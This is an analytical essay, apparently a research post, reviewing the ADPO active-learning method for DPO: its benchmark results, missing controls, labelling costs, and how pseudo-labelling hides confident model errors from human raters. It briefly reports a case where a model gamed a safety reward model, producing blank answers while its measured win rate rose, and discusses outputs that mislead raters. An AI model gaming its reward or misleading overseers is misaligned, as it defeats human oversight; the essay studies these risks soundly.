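On Zephyr-Beta, ADPO gains 3.08 points on average with about a quarter of the labels. TruthfulQA accounts for 77% of that gain, while ARC and HellaSwag each rise by about one point. DPO stays slightly ahead on the two tests of open-ended answers, which are closer to what preference training is for. Coming that close with 16,000 labels is still a good result, but it is more accurate to say that ADPO matches DPO with a quarter of the labels than that it beats DPO.

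On Zephyr-Gemma, ADPO beats DPO on both open-ended tests, clearly on MT-Bench and by 0.13 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval lead looks much larger in the paper's discussion because Ji and colleagues quote 15.85 as ADPO's length-controlled win rate. Their table lists 15.85 as the raw win rate, against 10.70 for DPO. Controlling for length matters a great deal here because both Gemma models write answers about five times as long as the Zephyr-Beta models do.

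ADPO also saves a smaller share of queries on Zephyr-Gemma. It queried 54% of the pairs, so the "less than half" claim in the paper's conclusion holds for only one of the two models. One likely reason is that training on 6,751 pairs lasts only about 105 steps, and the margins are still growing from zero for a good part of that time.

Ji and colleagues also tested two earlier active-learning methods for DPO. APL, from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), requests labels for the pairs with the largest margins, the reverse of ADPO. AE-DPO, from *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023), switches off random parts of the network several times and picks the prompts on which the predictions vary most. On Zephyr-Beta, APL averaged 62.89 with 30,000 queries and AE-DPO averaged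 63.28 with 28,000, both well below ADPO. On Zephyr-Gemma, they averaged 65.01 and 66.04, also below ADPO.

The argument for APL's rule is that confident mistakes are worth finding because they produce large updates, and Muldrew and colleagues expect them to be common early in training. But at a margin of zero, the update has a weight of 0.5 whichever response the labeler prefers. At a large margin, the weight is small when the model is right and large when it is wrong, so it averages more than 0.5 only if the model is wrong more than half the time. By this measure, ADPO's use of small margins looks sensible, although a large update is not necessarily informative.

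### The gain comes with the pseudo-labels

To test what the pseudo-labels contribute, Ji and colleagues ran a version of ADPO that ignores confident pairs instead of guessing their labels. On Zephyr-Beta, this version averaged 62.90 with 34,000 queries, almost the same as DPO's 62.80. Without pseudo-labels, the TruthfulQA score fell from 52.25 to 45.28. The query rule alone therefore saves nearly half the labels but doesn't improve quality. Of the two baselines, APL reached the same average with fewer queries, and AE-DPO reached a slightly higher average with even fewer.

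Pseudo-labels also account for much of the saving. With the same threshold, adding them cut the number of queries from 34,000 to 16,000. This fits the arithmetic above, in which each pseudo-label widens the margin on its own pair and on similar pairs, so more of them clear the threshold. Part of the drop in queries comes from the model becoming more confident by training on its own predictions.

ADPO's confidence in its predictions was somewhat too high. By step 950, it had assigned 43,904 pseudo-labels, of which 33,488, or 76.3%, matched the dataset. Its stated confidence in each was above 78.6%, so a well-calibrated model would have matched the dataset more than 78.6% of the time. In the caption to these figures, Ji and colleagues present a "correct rate" that stays "below 25%" as a sign of reliability, but they must mean the error rate, which ended at 23.7%. ADPO trained against the dataset's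 label on about 10,400 pairs, or one in six of all the pairs used by that step.

It is odd that this should help. The threshold sweep makes it odder. On Zephyr-Beta, Ji and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 4.0, which took the number of queries from 3,200 to 58,000. About 6,000 labels were enough to match DPO on the multiple-choice tests. Averages stayed between 65.6 and 65.9 for $\gamma$ from 1.0 to 1.5, and at high thresholds the results drifted back towards DPO's. They repeated part of the sweep with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights:

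| Threshold γ (LoRA runs) | Queries | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16k | 48.41 | 64.26 |
| 1.3 | 24k | 47.56 | 64.16 |
| 1.5 | 32k | 45.52 | 63.33 |
| 1.8 | 43k | 43.20 | 62.08 |
| DPO, all labels | 62k | 41.88 | 61.60 |

Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that ADPO is robust to the choice of threshold. In the same results, the model scored lower the more real labels it received. If ADPO worked by finding the most informative labels, extra labels might be wasted, but they shouldn't lower the score.

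One possible explanation is that pseudo-labels, which always widen margins, move the model further from its reference than DPO does at the same $\beta$, and that this happens to raise TruthfulQA scores. Running DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would be a simple test, but Ji and colleagues report only $\beta = 0.1$ for both methods. Another possibility is that the pseudo-labels reduce the effect of noise in the dataset's labels. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

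### The missing controls

The most important missing experiment is plain DPO on 16,000 randomly chosen pairs. DPO's own curves on Zephyr-Beta level off after about 15,000 labels on HellaSwag, 20,000 on TruthfulQA and 30,000 on ARC, so a good part of the 62,000 labels may have been unnecessary for any method. The curves can't replace this experiment because they show checkpoints from the middle of a long run, before the learning rate has decayed, and a complete run on 16,000 pairs could do better than the checkpoint at 16,000.

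Random selection is a standard control in this field, and Muldrew and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues both included it in their experiments. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that an APL-style rule had almost no advantage in win rate over random selection when both used the same number of labels.

A second control would query 16,000 pairs at random and pseudo-label the rest. Since the gain over DPO appears only with pseudo-labels, this run would show whether it matters which pairs ADPO queries. If random queries did as well, the useful part of ADPO would be self-training, and the margin test would be just one way of deciding when to start it.

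Ji and colleagues also report no repeated runs with different random seeds and no error bars. The seven-point difference on TruthfulQA is probably too large to be chance, particularly as a similar one appears on Zephyr-Gemma. The differences of 0.21 points on MT-Bench and 0.13 on AlpacaEval could easily be noise. The query counts also leave out the labels needed to choose $\gamma$. Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search on a small portion of the data, and a developer starting without labels would have to collect them for that portion too.

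## Would this make human oversight cheaper, and what would it miss?

If ADPO's savings carried over to human raters, a developer would buy 16,000 labels instead of the 62,000 that DPO uses. That could cut the labelling bill by up to three quarters, although fixed costs and waiting time would reduce the saving. There is some evidence that asking about uncertain pairs works better than asking about random ones, but little of it comes from tests of ADPO's own rule. Asking for fewer labels this way would also weaken oversight, because nobody sees the pairs on which the model is confidently wrong.

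### What 46,000 fewer labels are worth

A simple model of the bill is

$$\text{cost} = \text{queries} \times \text{price per label} + \text{overhead}.$$

Published prices for preference labels vary widely. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) puts a human comparison at 67 US cents, based on Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words and an example of 304 words, and the same comparison by GPT-4 at 6 cents. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of ¥6.3, a little under a dollar, for a pair labelled by three people. For 2026, Lambert's textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a label from an AI judge at less than a cent.

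| Price per label (US dollars) | 62,000 labels | 16,000 labels | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (AI judge, 2026) | 620 | 160 | 460 |
| 0.67 (person, 2023) | 41,540 | 10,720 | 30,820 |
| 1 (person, 2026, low end) | 62,000 | 16,000 | 46,000 |
| 10 (person, 2026, high end) | 620,000 | 160,000 | 460,000 |

At AI prices, nobody would redesign a training run to save 460 dollars. The method is worth having only where people do the labelling.

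Overhead reduces the percentage saved. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a smaller contract as costing about 500,000 dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor first have to agree on detailed instructions, and the buyer needs its training and evaluation systems ready before the first batch arrives. Most of this setup work is the same for 16,000 labels as for 62,000. If the setup cost 62,000 dollars, as much as DPO's labels at a dollar each, the total would fall from 124,000 to 78,000 dollars, a saving of 37% instead of 74%.

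The price per label could also rise. ADPO sends people the pairs that the model is least able to separate, which may take a careful rater longer to judge. The saving on labels would disappear if labeling these pairs cost 3.9 times as much as labeling an average pair. That seems unlikely for everyday chat but more plausible for long technical answers.

A laboratory's savings would also depend on how much human data it still buys. Lambert reports that AI now writes most of the example answers used for instruction tuning. Academic studies find that AI preference labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, while people still create the benchmarks and reference answers. Outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI labels used for the latest models.

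Instead of using pseudo-labels, a developer could have an AI judge label all 46,000 pairs not sent to people for under 460 dollars. Lambert cites research in which the best results came from sending the difficult cases to people and most of the rest to AI. Ji and colleagues didn't test that combination.

### Stored labels answer instantly

The ADPO experiments used stored preference labels, so no one answered queries as the model trained. GPT-4 supplied the labels for the larger dataset, *UltraFeedback*. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

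The pairs also depend on those scores, since the Zephyr developers paired the top-scoring response with one of the other three. A developer without labels couldn't build such pairs. If two responses were drawn at random from the four, they would be 1.67 places apart in the ranking on average, instead of 2. The model would probably guess less accurately on these closer pairs, which would leave more pairs to query.

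The prompts that Cui and colleagues collected include every question from TruthfulQA, the benchmark that accounts for most of ADPO's gain over DPO. Unless someone removed those questions from the version that Ji and colleagues used, both methods trained on the test questions. This wouldn't explain the difference between their scores, but it would make TruthfulQA a poor benchmark for comparing them.

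Real raters would also take time. In a footnote to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji and colleagues say that querying people during training may be slower than collecting a large set of labels at once. ADPO can't update the model until each batch's queries are answered, and the next queries depend on the updated model. A Zephyr-Beta run has about 950 updates. If each round of labelling took an hour, the run would last about 40 days instead of nine hours.

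If labels arrived weekly, a developer would have to split the run into a few large rounds and use the model from each round to choose the pairs for the next. The developer would have to choose the first round's pairs at random, because every margin is zero at the start. ADPO also concentrates its queries early in training. In a labelling contract, raters are still learning the task during the early batches, and Lambert expects buyers to throw out a larger share of that data.

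### Do chosen pairs beat random ones?

The ADPO experiments did not include a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen pairs, but several other studies did. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), Yang, Cui and colleagues tested the selection rule closest to ADPO's. They sampled eight responses per prompt from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and selected pairs by their implicit reward margin, using a reward model instead of people to label them. Training on the pairs with the smallest margins gave higher win rates than training on random pairs, while training on those with the largest margins gave lower ones. Adding the 5,000 largest-margin pairs to a set of 15,000 small-margin pairs also lowered the win rate. They got better results when they collected more of the labels in early rounds, as ADPO does.

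Oh and colleagues compared random selection with an APL-style rule that keeps the pairs with the largest margins, so their results don't test ADPO. Their models had up to seven billion parameters and generated new responses throughout training, and the judges ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. Neither selection method was consistently better. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones. With a small reward model judging, Llama-3.2-3B reached 74% with random pairs, averaged over three very uneven runs, and 97% with selected ones. The lack of a consistent gain isn't very surprising, given what Yang and colleagues found about large margins.

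Selecting pairs did prevent some collapses. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs, its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, though the three runs with each judge differed greatly. With selected pairs, the average stayed within half a point of its starting value.

Oh and colleagues also object to the computing time. Each cycle of querying and updating took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without. The objection doesn't apply to ADPO, which computes its margins as part of ordinary DPO training. The extra time would hardly matter with human raters anyway. If a graphics processor rents for four dollars an hour, three more minutes cost about 20 cents, less than a single human label.

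Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Yang and colleagues. They had 30 models answer each prompt, compared several rules for picking two of the answers, and had a language model label each pair. They then trained one model with DPO and a separate reward model on the dataset from each rule. The scores below are gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

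| How the rule picks two answers | DPO model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS: a large predicted gap in quality | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: the largest gap that is plausible | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen: a 32B model's answer over a 0.6B model's, unlabelled | 0.137 | 0.100 |

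Training DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the large-gap rules gave better models than training on 60,000 random pairs. The claim that these rules need as little as one sixth of the data is based on this result. InfoMax, the rule most like APPO's width test, did worse than random selection.

This result may count against ADPO less than it seems to, because ADPO requests labels for small-gap pairs but also trains on large-gap pairs without requesting labels for them. The last row of the table suggests that training on those unlabeled pairs is reasonable. DeltaQwen uses no labels and assumes that the larger model's answer is better, and it produced the best DPO model. It also produced the worst reward model, so the result doesn't extend to every use of the data.

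The conflict with Yang and colleagues probably comes from which models generated the responses. Their responses all came from one model, and even when the margin was largest, the favored response was better only 61% to 63% of the time. A large margin often didn't reflect a real difference in quality. Real differences are common among answers from 30 models of very different sizes.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest reduction in labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the win rate of conventional offline training on 200,000. They used a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated the raters with a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, a figure they got by extending the curve for offline training to a billion labels,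 5,000 times as many as in their data.

Asghari and colleagues compared two versions of their method to separate two possible sources of the gain. One version updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels, but asks about two responses picked at random from 16. The full version instead picks the two responses on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagrees most about the likely winner. The random version improves on offline training because it updates frequently. Most of what the full version adds comes from the choice of queries, though it also has a slightly different reward network. Both steps helped, but the paper shows the split only as curves, without numbers for either part, and the tenfold saving is for the two combined.

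The full version asks raters about uncertain pairs, but much of the language model's training uses the responses that the reward model ranks highest and lowest. That fits the results of Melikidze and colleagues, who found that uncertain pairs were useful for a reward model and clear contrasts were useful for DPO. ADPO similarly asks for labels on close pairs and pseudo-labels clear ones.

However, ADPO has neither the ensemble nor the separate reward model that Asghari and colleagues relied on. When they updated the language model directly from preferences, the results were somewhat better than with offline training but not competitive with their main method.

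### A confident mistake reaches nobody

In the Zephyr-Beta run, about 24% of the pseudo-labels contradicted GPT-4's label, and ADPO would never have sent those pairs to a rater.

People also disagree with each other. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of human raters, who could also call a tie. GPT-4 agreed with an individual rater 59.7% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another, and with the raters' majority vote 68.6% of the time. Some of the pseudo-labels that GPT-4 contradicted were therefore probably right. But this comparison makes ADPO look better than it should, because allowing ties lowers agreement, and the pairs on which a model is confident ought to be easy ones, where people disagree less.

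The distribution of errors matters more than their number. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Suppose a model has learned to prefer long answers, and 1,000 pairs each contain a long wrong answer and a short correct one. If human raters make independent mistakes 30% of the time, about 700 of their labels still favour the correct answer. DPO then moves the model towards a margin of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in favour of the correct answers. If the model starts with a margin above 1.3 in favour of the long answers, ADPO labels all 1,000 pairs wrongly and increases that margin. Human labels on similar pairs with smaller margins could still reduce it, if there are any such pairs.

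The error rate could be much higher on other data. UltraFeedback's responses come from models of very different ability, which makes many winners easy to guess. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, where one model wrote all the responses, pseudo-labels on the largest-margin pairs would have been wrong 37% to 39% of the time.

An automatic labeller can fail badly when nobody is checking. Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B using a reward model designed for safety, and the responses kept getting shorter until all 16 in a sample were blank, while the measured win rate rose above 70%. A person shown one blank response would have spotted the problem immediately. ADPO wouldn't fail in quite this way, because it trains on a fixed set of responses.

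Pseudo-labels also weaken the link between a developer's instructions and the model. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, notes that outsiders can't check whether a commercial model reflects the instructions its raters received. With ADPO, most training labels would not come from those raters. If the developer changed the instructions during training, only the labels for pairs ADPO queried afterward would directly reflect the change.

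### Auditing 5% of the skipped pairs

A developer could find out how often the model is confidently wrong by sending people a random sample of the pairs that ADPO skips. With 46,000 skipped pairs, a 5% sample is 2,300 labels. If the true rate of disagreement is 24%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{2300}} \approx 0.017,$$

or slightly under 2 percentage points. At a dollar per label, the audit costs 2,300 dollars and reduces the saving from 74% of the labels to 70%. The sample should cover the whole run, since the model's confidence changes as it trains, but the labels can arrive in one batch at the end.

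At a threshold of 1.3, the model's own probabilities imply an error rate of at most 21.4% on skipped pairs, which gives the audit a benchmark. An audit that finds an error rate of 24% would be just precise enough to show that the model is overconfident, and the developer could raise the threshold for the next run.

Rater mistakes inflate the measured rate. If the model is wrong on a fraction $e$ of the skipped pairs and a rater on a fraction $h$, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on a fraction

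$$m = e(1-h) + (1-e)h.$$

With $e = 0.10$ and $h = 0.20$, that gives 26%, mostly from rater error. A second rater for each pair would let the developer estimate $e$ and $h$ separately, but would double the number of labels to 4,600. In this example, the two raters would disagree $2h(1-h) = 32\%$ of the time, which gives $h = 0.20$ and then $e = 0.10$.

An overall rate can also hide a serious problem in a small area. Suppose that 1% of the skipped pairs concern medication doses and that the model is wrong about all of them. The audit would include about 23 of these pairs, but they would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. The developer would notice the problem only by breaking the results down by topic. If the topic had 46 pairs, there would be a 9% chance that the sample included none of them. Querying every pair, regardless of the margin, would be safer for topics where mistakes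 are dangerous.

### Where raters can't judge the answers

All of this assumes that people can tell which response is better. Asghari and colleagues expect that to become too hard as AI systems produce more complex work. They suggest having AI help with the comparison. For instance, it could give a reason to prefer one response, and a person could check that reason.

Because ADPO needs fewer labels, a developer could spend more on each one. A budget of $62,000 would buy 62,000 labels at a dollar each, or 16,000 at about $3.90 each. The extra money per label would pay for more time per comparison or for raters who know the subject, which would help when raters are careless or rushed.

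It would help less with responses that mislead even careful raters. If 60% of them prefer a persuasive but faulty proof to a correct one, DPO learns the wrong preference whether it trains on 16,000 labels or 62,000. A random audit would miss the problem too, because it would count the model as correct whenever the model made the same mistake as the raters.
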